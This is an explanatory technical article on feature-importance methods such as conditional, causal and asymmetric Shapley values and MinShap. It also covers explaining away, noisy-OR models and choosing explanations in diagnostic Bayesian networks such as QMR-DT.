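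When both thermometers read 1, g outputs 1, just like f. But the marginal v for x₁ alone is calculated by keeping x₁ at 1 and drawing x₂ from its overall distribution. About 16% of the draws are below −1, and g adds 10 for each of them, which raises v from 1 to 2.59. The marginal Shapley values become 1.79 and −0.79, so the second thermometer appears to have lowered the output substantially. The conditional values stay at 0.55 and 0.45, because x₂ is almost never below −1 when x₁ is 1.

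The value −0.79 correctly describes g as a formula, and a tester who wants to know how g would respond to a broken thermometer might find it useful. But it is misleading as an explanation of a prediction for two working thermometers, because it comes from a part of the formula that plays no role when both work. An attacker could also exploit this by changing the model only where no real data lie.

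Permutation importance has the same problem, because shuffling one feature's values also creates unrealistic combinations. If the target is x₁, g makes almost no errors. After x₂ is shuffled, the first reading exceeds the second by more than 2 in 7.9% of cases, and g's prediction is off by 10 in each of them. This raises the mean squared error from almost zero to 7.9, although the variance of the target is only 1.

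Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) criticised this practice in a paper called *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, whose subtitle adds that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The additional model can be one that predicts the target without the feature, or one that predicts the feature from the others, so that the replacement values are realistic. The usual names for these approaches are leave-one-covariate-out and conditional permutation importance. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that under squared error both measure the same thing,

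E[Var(E[Y | X] | X₋ⱼ)],

where Y is the target and X₋ⱼ stands for all features except j. This is how much of the predictable variation in Y remains unknown when one has every feature but j. In the thermometer example, with x₁ as the target, it is 0.19 for the first reading and 0 for the second. The remaining 0.81 of the variance belongs to neither, because either thermometer could supply it. If the two readings were always identical, both scores would be zero.

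RelShap rules out impossible combinations of inputs without estimating a full conditional distribution. Its main example is a 35-year-old whose loan application fails. The model's inputs include age and life stage ("young", "middle" or "older"). Kernel SHAP, a common way to calculate marginal values, gives life stage the largest score, +0.23. Some of the cases it uses to calculate that score combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older", copied from a 63-year-old applicant. RelShap detects that each age in the data goes with exactly one life stage and enforces this rule. Life stage then scores zero and age gets the largest score, although Lee and colleagues note that the score need not be exactly zero in other examples.

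This works for rules without exceptions, but a correlation of 0.9 allows exceptions. When RelShap has no rules to enforce, it draws unknown features from their overall distribution, so it would still give the second thermometer −0.79 in model g.

An optional setting traces each row back to the original database. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so fixing the age also fixes the applicant's job and total payments. Age then works almost like an identification number, and its Shapley value may include credit that belongs to the other two inputs. A larger database, with many applicants of each age, would reduce this problem.

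### Estimating the conditional distribution

For the thermometers, the conditional expectation is a simple multiplication, but with real data, analysts have to estimate it for every set of known features. Olsen and Christensen describe two methods, which are to draw realistic values for the unknown features and average the model's outputs, or to train a new model that predicts f(x) from the known features alone. Training a separate model for each set usually works best, but 14 features give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sets.

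Olsen and Christensen tried to avoid this training with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It uses a table of examples to make predictions for new cases without further training. The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so the researchers averaged the squared gap between each prediction and its estimated v(S) over cases and sets. A lower score is better, though even a perfect estimate would not score zero.

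The improvement was largest on measurements of abalone, a shellfish, where the average correlation between features is 0.89. Treating the features as independent, as marginal values do, gave a gap of 9.1. The best earlier method reached 1.18 in about 12 hours, and TabPFN reached 1.14 in about four minutes. The times aren't strictly comparable, because only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. On a dataset with 14 features, TabPFN explained 162 cases in about three days instead of 35, but its gap was slightly larger than the best method's.

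TabPFN did worse with models whose output changes in jumps. For a random forest that predicts wine quality, its lowest error was 0.129, about 80% higher than the 0.071 from a method that itself used random forests. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse on such models. Assuming independence gave an error of 0.145, so for this model TabPFN, the faster method, achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

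An estimated importance also needs a margin of error. Gnasso gives one for a global version of conditional Shapley values, which divides the variance of the model's output among the features. In the thermometer example, that variance is 1. Knowing the first reading removes all of it, and knowing the second removes 0.81. Averaging over the two orders gives

Ψ₁ = ½(1 + 0.19) = 0.595 and Ψ₂ = ½(0.81 + 0) = 0.405.

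With real data, Gnasso fits a distribution to the features, draws values for the unknown features from it and compares the average output with the actual prediction. Squaring this difference would overstate it, because the random noise in the draws is squared too and cannot cancel. He therefore splits the draws into two halves and multiplies the difference from one half by the difference from the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. The spread of the results across cases gives a confidence interval.

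In simulations with independent features and 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals did so only 73% and 68% of the time, and more data did not solve the problem. The intervals were too narrow because the standard error understated how much the estimates varied. Gnasso recommends reporting one joint importance for features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, or using a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. This advice would apply to the thermometers. A joint score for the pair would be more reliable but would no longer divide the credit between them.

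Even a reliable interval doesn't show that the model uses a feature. In another of Gnasso's simulations, the model was f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The conditional importance of the unused x₂ is 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 runs. The marginal importance of x₂ is zero, and its interval excluded zero in only 5% of runs. Gnasso describes his measure as a valid statement of "model-internal feature use", which is hard to reconcile with this result. When he applied the method to data on concrete and on Californian house prices, all eight features in each dataset were statistically significant. This is evidence that each feature carries information about the predictions, but not that removing one would change the model.

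### Adding knowledge about causes

Ordinary Shapley values average over all orders, so neither feature has priority. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give an example where this seems wrong. Two videos on a website are identical because one is an unauthorised copy of the other. Dividing the credit equally would reward the copycat, and the videos' content doesn't show who made the original.

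Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values for such situations in 2020. These are calculated with the same conditional value function, but averaged only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ influences x₂, the only permitted order reveals x₁ first, and the values for the thermometers are (1, 0). If x₂ influences x₁, the only permitted order reveals x₂ first, and the values are (0.1, 0.9). The ordinary conditional values, (0.55, 0.45), are the average of these two pairs.

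Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in the same year, change the value function instead. They use the expected output if someone set the known features to their values in the real world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. Warming the second thermometer by hand raises x₂ but does not change x₁. The two readings are correlated because the air temperature affects both, so the causal values are (1, 0).

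| What produces the correlation | Asymmetric values | Causal values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ influences x₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ influences x₁ | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| something else influences both | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) |

Marginal values are also called "interventional", so they can be confused with causal ones. A marginal value describes what happens if someone changes a number in the model's input, while a causal value describes what happens if someone changes the thing that the number measures, which may change other features too.

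Both kinds of value need information that the data usually can't provide. Asymmetric values require knowing at least part of the causal order. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) point out in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that causal values also require knowing whether two features correlated without a known direction influence each other or share an unobserved cause. In clinical prediction, this is often unknown, and the truth may be a mixture of the two, so they chose asymmetric values for their own study.

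The study used data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer. The model predicts how long patients remain free of relapse from their gene activity, tumour stage, age, sex and tumour location. The C-index measures its accuracy as the proportion of pairs of patients that it puts in the right order, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The full model scored 0.754 on patients held back for testing.

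A model retrained without the genes still scored 0.731, a drop of only 0.023. This drop understates the genes' contribution, because tumour stage carries some of the same information and makes up for much of the loss. Ordinary conditional Shapley values, which divide this shared information between the two inputs, gave the genes 0.130 and tumour stage 0.091. The researchers then assumed that genes influence tumour stage and not the reverse, and kept only the orders in which genes come first. This raised the genes' share to 0.173 and lowered that of tumour stage to 0.062.

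The calculation assumes that genes influence tumour stage, so the rise from 0.130 to 0.173 is not evidence that they do. If that assumption is right, 0.173 is a reasonable estimate of how much predictive information originates with the genes, including what passes through tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting even asymmetric values causally without further assumptions.

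Gao and Zhao propose a different measure that also starts from a causal diagram. It is how much the outcome would vary if one replaced only the part of a feature that its causes do not determine. For the thermometers, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ if x₁ influences x₂. If x₂ influences x₁, it gives 0.19 for x₁ and 0.81 for x₂, because most of the variation in x₁ then comes from x₂.

### Sharing information or discarding it

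Du and colleagues argue that the right measure of importance depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to save money on tests should treat shared information as redundant, since it only needs to pay for that information once. A scientist who wants to know which measurements reflect a disease may prefer to credit every measurement that does, and Du and colleagues designed their method, Disentangled Feature Importance, for this purpose.

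It first transforms the features into new ones that are independent of each other, then measures the importance of the new features, and finally passes this importance back to the original features according to how strongly they respond to each new one. For the thermometers, one can write

x₁ = 0.847·z₁ + 0.531·z₂ and x₂ = 0.531·z₁ + 0.847·z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are independent and have a variance of 1. If the target is x₁, then z₁ accounts for 0.847² = 0.718 of its variance and z₂ for 0.282. The first thermometer receives 0.718 of z₁'s share and 0.282 of z₂'s, which comes to 0.595. The second receives the remaining 0.405.

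These are the same figures as for Gnasso's conditional importance. The two methods agree for linear models with two features but may not agree in general. Du and colleagues' method doesn't require retraining or estimating many conditional distributions, but the user has to choose a transformation, and a different choice can change the scores. The scores also describe the best possible prediction of the target, not a particular fitted model, so the user can't tell from them whether a given model uses the second thermometer.

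*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum, so a feature counts as important only if it contributes in every order in which the features can be added. The paper illustrates this with a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the target, with new noise at each step. Once X₃ is known, the other two features don't improve the prediction. Yet the Shapley values, which here measure reductions in squared error, are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so all three features seem important. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only X₃ counts as important.

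In the thermometer example, the second reading adds 0.81 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after x₁, so its minimum contribution is zero. The first reading adds at least 0.19. The table gives the global importance of both readings, for the model f and with x₁ as the target.

| Measure | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley importance | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley importance | 0.595 | 0.405 |
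| Disentangled Feature Importance | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 0.19 | 0 |
| MinShap | 0.19 | 0 |

Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on simulated data with 20 features, some of them correlated. It picked out the relevant features more accurately than leave-one-covariate-out and two other selection methods. When they repeated leave-one-covariate-out on many subsamples and kept only the features it selected often, that method did about as well as MinShap in three of four settings but took much longer.

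MinShap relies on the assumption that a feature which adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti prove this for data in which the target does not influence any feature, provided no effects cancel out exactly. Many medical datasets violate the first condition, because symptoms and test results are effects of the disease the model predicts. In the diabetes example, breakfast adds nothing on its own, so its minimum contribution is zero and MinShap would discard it, even though a good model must use it to adjust for its effect on the glucose reading.

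## Two possible causes of one event: the earthquake and the truck

The thermometer examples included measurements of every variable, and the difficulty was dividing credit among the inputs. When the variables of interest are latent, inference gives a posterior over combinations of causes, but people usually ask about one cause at a time.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, illustrate the problem with a network of three variables. A house jumps. An earthquake may have made it jump, or a truck may have hit it, and these two hidden causes are rare and independent of each other. Each variable is either on or off, and the probability that it is on is

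σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the variable's bias plus the weights on the arrows from any causes that are on. The biases are −10 for the earthquake, −10 for the truck and −20 for the jump. Both arrows have a weight of 20.

### The posterior over four combinations

The earthquake and the truck each have a probability of σ(−10) = 0.0000454, or about one in 22,000. The total input to the jump is −20 with neither cause, 0 with one and 20 with both, so the house almost never jumps with neither, jumps half the time with one, and almost always jumps with both. The posterior probability of each combination, given that the house jumped, is its prior probability times the probability that it makes the house jump, divided by the sum of these products over all four combinations.

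| Earthquake | Truck | Prior | Probability of a jump | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99991 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000045 |
| yes | no | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.499955 |
| no | yes | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.499955 |
| yes | yes | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000045 |

The first and last rows have the same posterior for opposite reasons. Having neither an earthquake nor a truck is by far the most common situation, but a house almost never jumps without one of them. The two together would certainly make it jump, but they almost never coincide.

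After the jump, the probability of a truck is 0.5. If a seismograph then confirms an earthquake, the probability of a truck falls to 0.00009, or one in 11,000. This is still twice the prior, because a truck together with an earthquake would have doubled the chance of a jump. If the seismograph rules out an earthquake, the probability of a truck rises to 0.9999.

### What separate probabilities leave out

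Suppose a report lists the causes one at a time: earthquake 50%, truck 50%. Both figures are correct. But, as with the coins and the bell, a reader who treats them as independent will wrongly conclude that there is a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. Each 25% is about 5,500 times too high. A factorised posterior makes the same mistake because it treats each latent variable as independent of the others given the data. It puts half its probability on these two combinations, whose true total probability is 0.00009.

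The other common summary is the single best explanation. This network doesn't have one, because the two middle rows have exactly the same probability. A program that returns the best row will return whichever of the two it checks first. If earthquakes were 10% more common, the program would return "earthquake", with a probability of about 52%. Its output would look the same if that probability were 99%.

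Variational methods, which replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution, can also hide the tie. Hinton and colleagues explain that the simpler distribution gives a lower bound on the log probability of the data, and the goal of training is to raise that bound. The gap between the bound and the true value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the simpler distribution fits the posterior. The gap is 3.96 for two independent probabilities of 50%, but only 0.69 for a distribution that is certain there was an earthquake and no truck. By this measure, picking one cause arbitrarily is better than reporting two correct probabilities as if they were independent.

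A one-sentence description of the joint posterior avoids both mistakes: almost certainly exactly one of the two happened, and they are equally likely. Henrion and Druzdzel (1991), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, describe a program that explains its conclusions in roughly this way. They had asked people to think aloud about a man called Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have a cold or an allergy to a cat. Many participants constructed short, coherent stories, such as "he has a cold, and there is no cat". The program also constructs such stories and gives their probabilities.

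In its version, a cold has a prior probability of 0.08. A cat is present with probability 0.1 and, if present, sets off the allergy with probability 0.8. A cold and an allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.9. Once Harry has sneezed, the program assigns a probability of 0.47 to a cold without a cat, 0.48 to a cat allergy without a cold, and the remaining 0.06 to less probable scenarios. By its calculation, Harry is slightly more likely than not to have a cold, with a probability of 0.52.

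Lists like this depend on how finely one divides the scenarios. The prior probability of an allergy is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the same as for a cold, so the two causes are equally probable. The allergy seems slightly more probable only because the program lists one kind of cold, in which a cat is present but causes no allergy, under "less probable". Still, the list is much less misleading than two separate figures of 0.52, which would suggest a 27% chance that Harry has both, when the correct figure is under 5%.

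Competition between causes can also pass along a chain. If Harry notices small paw prints on the furniture, a cat becomes more likely and the probability of a cold falls to 0.27. If he then hears a small dog barking in the next room, the probability of a cold rises back to just under 0.45. The dog accounts for the paw prints, which weakens the evidence for a cat and an allergy and makes a cold a more likely cause of the sneezing. Most participants easily worked out the direction of these changes, though they hardly ever used numbers.

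### The condition for explaining away

Harry's two possible illnesses compete, but not all causes do. Whether they do depends on four numbers. Suppose A and B are independent causes of an effect. Write c₁₁ for the probability of the effect when both are present, c₁₀ when only A is, c₀₁ when only B is and c₀₀ when neither is, and let b be the prior probability of B. Once someone has observed the effect, Bayes' theorem gives the odds of B with A confirmed and with A ruled out:

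A confirmed: b/(1 − b) × c₁₁/c₁₀
A ruled out: b/(1 − b) × c₀₁/c₀₀

The prior odds are the same in both lines, so the first is smaller whenever c₁₁/c₁₀ < c₀₁/c₀₀, or

c₁₁ × c₀₀ < c₁₀ × c₀₁.

When nobody knows about A, the probability of B lies between its values in the two cases, so confirming A lowers it exactly when this inequality holds. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, trace the direction of the effect to a property called product synergy. It is negative if the left side of the inequality is smaller, positive if it is larger, and zero if the sides are equal. How rare the causes are affects the size of the change but not its direction.

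For the house, the left side is about 0.000000002 and the right side is 0.25. In general, if nothing except A and B can produce the effect, c₀₀ is zero, and A and B will compete if each can produce it alone.

### Noisy-OR

The noisy-OR, a very common model of how causes combine, always meets this condition. Each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, which Henrion and Druzdzel call its causal strength. There may also be a leak, a small chance that something outside the model produces the effect. In Harry's case, a cat and a dog each have a 0.5 chance of leaving paw marks, and the leak is 0.1. Paw marks are absent only if every source fails to produce them, so with both animals present their probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.775.

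With strengths p and q and a leak l, the four probabilities are

c₀₀ = 1 − (1 − l)
c₁₀ = 1 − (1 − l)(1 − p)
c₀₁ = 1 − (1 − l)(1 − q)
c₁₁ = 1 − (1 − l)(1 − p)(1 − q),

and after multiplying out, almost everything cancels:

c₁₁c₀₀ − c₁₀c₀₁ = −(1 − l)pq.

This is negative whenever each cause can produce the effect and the leak probability is below 1. For the paw marks it is −0.225. The wet street and the coins-and-bell examples are also noisy-ORs, with strengths of 1 and no leak.

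Explaining away doesn't require a noisy-OR. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence*, introduce it in the usual way, for causes that contribute independently to the effect. The earthquake and the truck don't quite fit that description. If each had an independent one-half chance of making the house jump, together they would do so 75% of the time, but in the network the house then jumps practically always. They still explain each other away, as do any two causes with positive weights on a logistic variable.

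The two models differ when the effect doesn't occur. Agosta (1991), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models*, points out that the causes in a noisy-OR model remain independent when the effect is absent. If someone searches a house and finds no paw prints, a Persian cat and a tabby both become less likely, but learning that one is there doesn't change the probability of the other. Agosta also shows that, with two-valued variables, this independence can't hold both when the effect occurs and when it doesn't, unless one of the causes makes no difference to the effect. In the logistic network, learning of the earthquake makes the truck less likely even if the house stays still, because the house would almost certainly have jumped if both had happened.

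Druzdzel shows that uncertain evidence against a noisy-OR effect can reverse explaining away, so that confirming one cause makes the other more likely. Suppose a neighbour who is right four times in five says that the street is dry. The probability of rain drops from 0.3 to 0.11. If it then turns out that the cleaning lorry came, the street must have been wet and the neighbour was wrong, so the probability of rain goes back up to 0.3.

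### Causes that need each other

Causes also support each other when they produce the effect mainly in combination. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of smoke, which can come from flammable material and an ignition source together, or from something else. Suppose smoke has a probability of 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. The left side of the inequality is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the product synergy is positive. If each cause has a prior probability of 0.2, smoke raises the probability of an ignition source to 0.39, and finding flammable material raises it further, to 0.69.

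This result depends on smoke having other possible sources. If it had none, smoke would prove that both the material and the ignition source were there, so finding one could not make the other more likely.

### A third cause that nobody observed

One might hope to settle whether two causes compete by checking the inequality in every situation the model allows. Druzdzel gives a table in which this fails. An effect C has three independent causes, A, B and X, and its probability is as follows:

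| | X present | X absent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| only A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| only B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0 |

If X is present, 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 is less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so A and B compete. If X is absent, 0 is less than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they compete again. Now suppose nobody knows about X, which has a probability of 0.5. Averaging each row gives 0.99, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30, and

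0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 > 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25.

A and B now support each other, even though they compete whatever the truth about X is.

To see how this happens, let A and B also have prior probabilities of 0.5. These are the probabilities of B once someone has observed C:

| What is known about X | B before A is known | B after A is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| present | 0.561 | 0.553 |
| absent | 0.856 | 0.832 |
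| nothing | 0.651 | 0.664 |

In the first two rows, confirming A slightly lowers the probability of B. But A also competes with X, so when X is unknown, confirming A lowers the probability of X from 0.70 to 0.60. B is much more likely if X is absent, so this indirect effect raises the probability of B by more than the direct effect lowers it. The dog's barking raised the probability of Harry's cold in a similar way, through two negative links in a row.

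The reversal occurs if the probability of X is between about 0.13 and 0.85. It happens because the averages multiply, so the left side also contains the product of 0.99 from the column without X and 0.6 from the column with it. Neither of the separate checks includes such a mixed product. Druzdzel therefore proposes a stricter definition of negative product synergy, which requires

Σᵢ Σⱼ P(xᵢ) P(xⱼ) Dᵢⱼ ≤ 0

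for every possible distribution of X, where

Dᵢⱼ = P(C | A, B, xᵢ) P(C | no A, no B, xⱼ) − P(C | no A, B, xᵢ) P(C | A, no B, xⱼ).

Noisy-OR also passes this test. If X is an unobserved, independent cause in a noisy-OR, averaging over X produces another noisy-OR with a larger leak, and the product synergy remains negative for any leak below 1.

For other models, whether A and B are rival explanations can depend on whether the person asking knows about X, or on whether the model's builder included it. A two-cause model fitted to plenty of data from this system would contain the averaged figures. Its user would correctly conclude that evidence for A is evidence for B, but that conclusion would be wrong for anyone who had checked X.

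### Complementary priors

The earthquake and the truck are independent in the prior, so their dependence in the posterior comes entirely from the likelihood, which here is the probability that the house jumps given each combination of the two causes. Hinton and colleagues asked whether a different prior could cancel this dependence. A complementary prior does, because its correlations are exactly opposite to those in the likelihood. The posterior then factorises, so giving each cause a separate probability loses no information.

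For the house, such priors exist. With e and t equal to 1 if the earthquake or the truck is present and 0 otherwise, they include every prior of the form

P(e, t) ∝ [1 + e^(−20 + 20e + 20t)] × e^(a(e + t)),

where the e raised to a power is the usual constant and a is any number. The bracket is the denominator of the logistic function, so it cancels when one multiplies by the probability of a jump or of no jump. What remains is one factor for the earthquake and one for the truck.

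Setting a to −15 keeps each cause about as rare as before, at one in 22,000, and doesn't change the probability of a jump for each combination of causes. After a jump, each cause now has a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying the two gives the correct probability of both, 98.7%, so a report that lists the causes separately would be complete.

But it would describe a different world, because the prior can cancel the competition only by assuming that when there is an earthquake, a truck also hits the house 98.7% of the time. In the original network, the causes were independent before the jump was observed and had an almost perfect negative correlation afterwards. The complementary prior makes them independent after the jump by giving them a strong positive correlation beforehand. Someone who believes that trucks and earthquakes are unrelated can't adopt this prior just to make the answer easier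 to state, because it changes the answer from "one or the other" to "almost certainly both".

Hinton's *UCL Tutorial on Deep Belief Nets* compares when hidden variables are dependent in two types of network. In a directed network with one hidden layer, arrows run from the hidden causes to the data, and the causes are independent at first but become dependent once the data are observed. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, symmetrical connections join the hidden and visible variables, and the hidden variables are dependent at first but independent given the data. Hinton warns that intuitions from directed networks are very misleading for undirected ones.

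Some models have no complementary prior at all. The same prior has to work whatever the data turn out to be, and Hinton and colleagues prove that this is possible only for likelihoods of the form

P(x | y) = exp(Σⱼ Φⱼ(x, yⱼ) + β(x)) / Ω(y),

provided no probability is zero. Here x is the data, y stands for all the hidden variables, and each Φⱼ involves only one of them. Only the denominator Ω may combine the hidden variables, because the prior can cancel it. A noisy-OR with two working causes doesn't have this form. Its causes compete when the effect is present, so the prior would have to correlate them positively, but when the effect is absent there is no competition to cancel and the correlation would remain.

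Hinton and colleagues use complementary priors to make large networks faster to train. The hidden variables in those networks have no agreed meaning beforehand, so assuming that they are correlated contradicts nothing known about them, unlike the same assumption about trucks and earthquakes. Hinton and colleagues get the necessary prior from an infinite stack of layers that share the same weights, which is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine. They learn the bottom layer with the weights shared, freeze it, and then let the weights above it change. The prior is then no longer complementary, so the factorised posterior for the bottom layer is again only an approximation.

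## Choosing an explanation in a diagnostic network with many causes

The house's jump had two possible causes, so the whole posterior fits in a table with four rows. A medical model may contain hundreds of possible causes, and a table of all their combinations would be too long for anyone to read. So someone has to decide which parts of the posterior to compute and which to show.

### Six hundred diseases and four thousand findings

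A well-known network of this size is QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of a diagnostic program called Quick Medical Reference. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011; first published in 1999) describes a network of about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results, in which all arrows run from diseases to findings. A patient can have several diseases at once, and the diseases are independent until somebody observes a finding.

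Each finding is a noisy-OR of its possible causes. If dⱼ is 1 when the patient has disease j and 0 otherwise, the probability that finding i is absent is

P(fᵢ = 0 | d) = (1 − qᵢ₀) × Πⱼ (1 − qᵢⱼ)^dⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is the chance that disease j alone produces the finding and qᵢ₀ is the leak. This is a product with one factor for each disease, so a negative finding, like the missing paw prints, leaves the causes independent.

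The probability of a positive finding is one minus this product, and the subtraction makes the probabilities of its possible causes depend on each other once the finding is observed. If a patient has a cough, evidence for one disease that can cause it makes the other possible causes less likely. If she also has a fever, any disease that can cause both symptoms links the two groups of possible causes, so evidence about a disease in one group can change the probability of a disease in the other.

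One can still calculate the posterior exactly by multiplying out the subtractions. Write a and b for the products that belong to two positive findings. Then

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab.

Each of the four terms is again a product with one factor per disease, which makes it easy to sum over all combinations of diseases. But each additional positive finding doubles the number of terms, so 20 give about a million terms and 36 give about 69 billion.

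Jaakkola and Jordan worked with 48 difficult cases from clinical conferences. The median case had 36 positive findings and the largest had 61. They estimated that the best exact algorithm for this network would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. Faster computers don't help much with the largest cases, because ten more positive findings multiply the work by about a thousand.

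### How close a fast approximation came

Their solution was to remove the coupling from some of the positive findings. The probability of a positive finding has the form 1 − e^(−x), where x is a sum with one term for each disease that the patient has, plus a constant for the leak. They replaced it with an upper bound,

1 − e^(−x) ≤ e^(ξx − c(ξ)),

where ξ is an adjustable number and c(ξ) depends only on ξ. The right-hand side splits into one factor per disease, as a negative finding does. A finding treated in this way multiplies the odds of each of its possible causes by a fixed amount, and it no longer makes them compete.

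The method keeps the full coupling for a limited number of findings, usually 8, 12 or 16. To choose them, it starts with bounds for all the positive findings and checks how much the overall bound would improve if it restored the exact form of each one. It then uses the exact form for the findings that would improve the bound most.

Four of the 48 cases had 20 or fewer positive findings, so Jaakkola and Jordan could compare the approximation with exact answers. The exact calculation took 27 seconds on average, and the approximation took 0.11 seconds when it treated eight positive findings exactly. The 20 diseases that were most probable according to the exact calculation all appeared in the first 23 on the approximate list. When the researchers ignored the other positive findings, it took more than the first 50 to include all 20.

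The evidence for the harder cases is weaker because nobody knew the right answers. The researchers instead ran a random sampling method twice, with 400,000 samples each time, and used the results as the standard in the 24 cases where both runs roughly agreed with mathematically guaranteed bounds. In these cases, the 20 most probable diseases by this standard were all among the first 30 on the approximate list. With a shorter run of the sampling method, they were spread over the first 70, even though that run took about 30 times as long as the approximation. The other 24 cases had no usable standard, and they may well be the ones where approximation is hardest.

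The method can also give guaranteed upper and lower limits for each disease's probability. Across all 48 cases, these limits were tight for about a third of the diseases and gave no information for nearly half. Jaakkola and Jordan attribute much of this problem to rounding errors in the exact part of their program.

All these tests concern the probability of one disease at a time, so an approximation could rank the diseases well and still be wrong about which of them occur together. Even with a perfect posterior, somebody would have to decide what to tell the doctor.

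### When the most probable explanation names the less probable disease

*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) compares several ways to turn a posterior into an explanation. The simplest is to report P(dⱼ | e) for each disease, where e stands for the findings. These probabilities leave out how the diseases combine. In one of the paper's examples, current flows through a circuit that should block it. This can happen if gate A is defective, or if gate B is defective together with C or D. The most probable single fault is B, with a probability of 0.65, but a defect in B alone would not let current through.

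A second method, the most probable explanation, avoids this by giving a value to every unobserved variable. It returns

argmax P(u | e),

the assignment u of all unobserved variables with the highest posterior probability. Suppose a patient's findings leave three possibilities. Disease B always comes with one of two incidental conditions, which affect neither the symptoms nor the treatment.

| Disease | Incidental condition | Posterior |
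|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.35 |
| B | first | 0.33 |
| B | second | 0.32 |

The most probable explanation is A, with a probability of 0.35. But B has a probability of 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, so a doctor who treats the patient for A will be wrong about two times in three. The method compares complete rows, and B's probability is split between two of them. If the model's builder had left out the incidental conditions, the same method would have selected B.

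One can avoid this by choosing in advance which variables the explanation should mention. The maximum a posteriori assignment, or MAP, is

argmax P(m | e) = argmax Σᵣ P(m, r | e),

where m is an assignment of the chosen variables and the sum runs over the values r of all the others. If the disease is the only chosen variable, the two rows for B are added together and B wins. If the incidental condition is also on the list, A wins again. The method therefore works only if the user already knows which details are irrelevant.

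Yuan and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Shimony, in which a man decides whether to go hiking or stay at home. He usually hikes if he is healthy and usually stays at home if he isn't. Suppose he is alive after his holiday. If the model treats hiking as a single option, the MAP explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, with a probability of 76%. If the model lists 100 equally good trails, each trail gets less than 1%. The MAP explanation is then that he was ill and stayed at home, at 15%, although the probability that he was healthy is still 84%.

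MAP can also include variables that did not contribute to the finding. In a small medical network called Asia, an abnormal X-ray can result from lung cancer or tuberculosis but not from bronchitis. MAP nevertheless explains the X-ray as lung cancer and bronchitis without tuberculosis. It has to mark every disease on the list as present or absent, and a patient with lung cancer is likely to smoke and therefore to have bronchitis too. The patient probably does have bronchitis, but that doesn't explain the X-ray. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) similarly notes that smoking can be a probable cause of shortness of breath without being the most relevant one.

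### The most relevant explanation

To leave out such details, Yuan and colleagues allow an explanation to mention any subset of the chosen variables. Their most relevant explanation is the partial assignment x with the highest generalised Bayes factor,

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x).

The score equals the odds of x after the findings divided by its odds before them. A score of 1 means the findings did not change the probability of x. If the findings made x more probable, adding a detail to x that does not further change the probability of the findings always lowers the score, so the method drops the detail.

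In the example with diseases A and B, the scores depend on the prior probabilities. Suppose these were 0.035 for A, 0.033 for B with the first condition and 0.032 for B with the second, and that the other patients have neither disease. The score of B is then

(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.065 / 0.935) = 26.7.

A scores 14.8, and B with either condition scores about 14. The most relevant explanation is therefore B without the incidental conditions.

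It also works well for the circuit. "B and C are defective" scores 42.6, "A is defective" scores 39.4 and "B and D are defective" scores 35.9. These are the three ways current could get through, and a program can list them all. Because of explaining away, the score of A drops from 39.4 to 1.03 once someone knows that B and C are defective.

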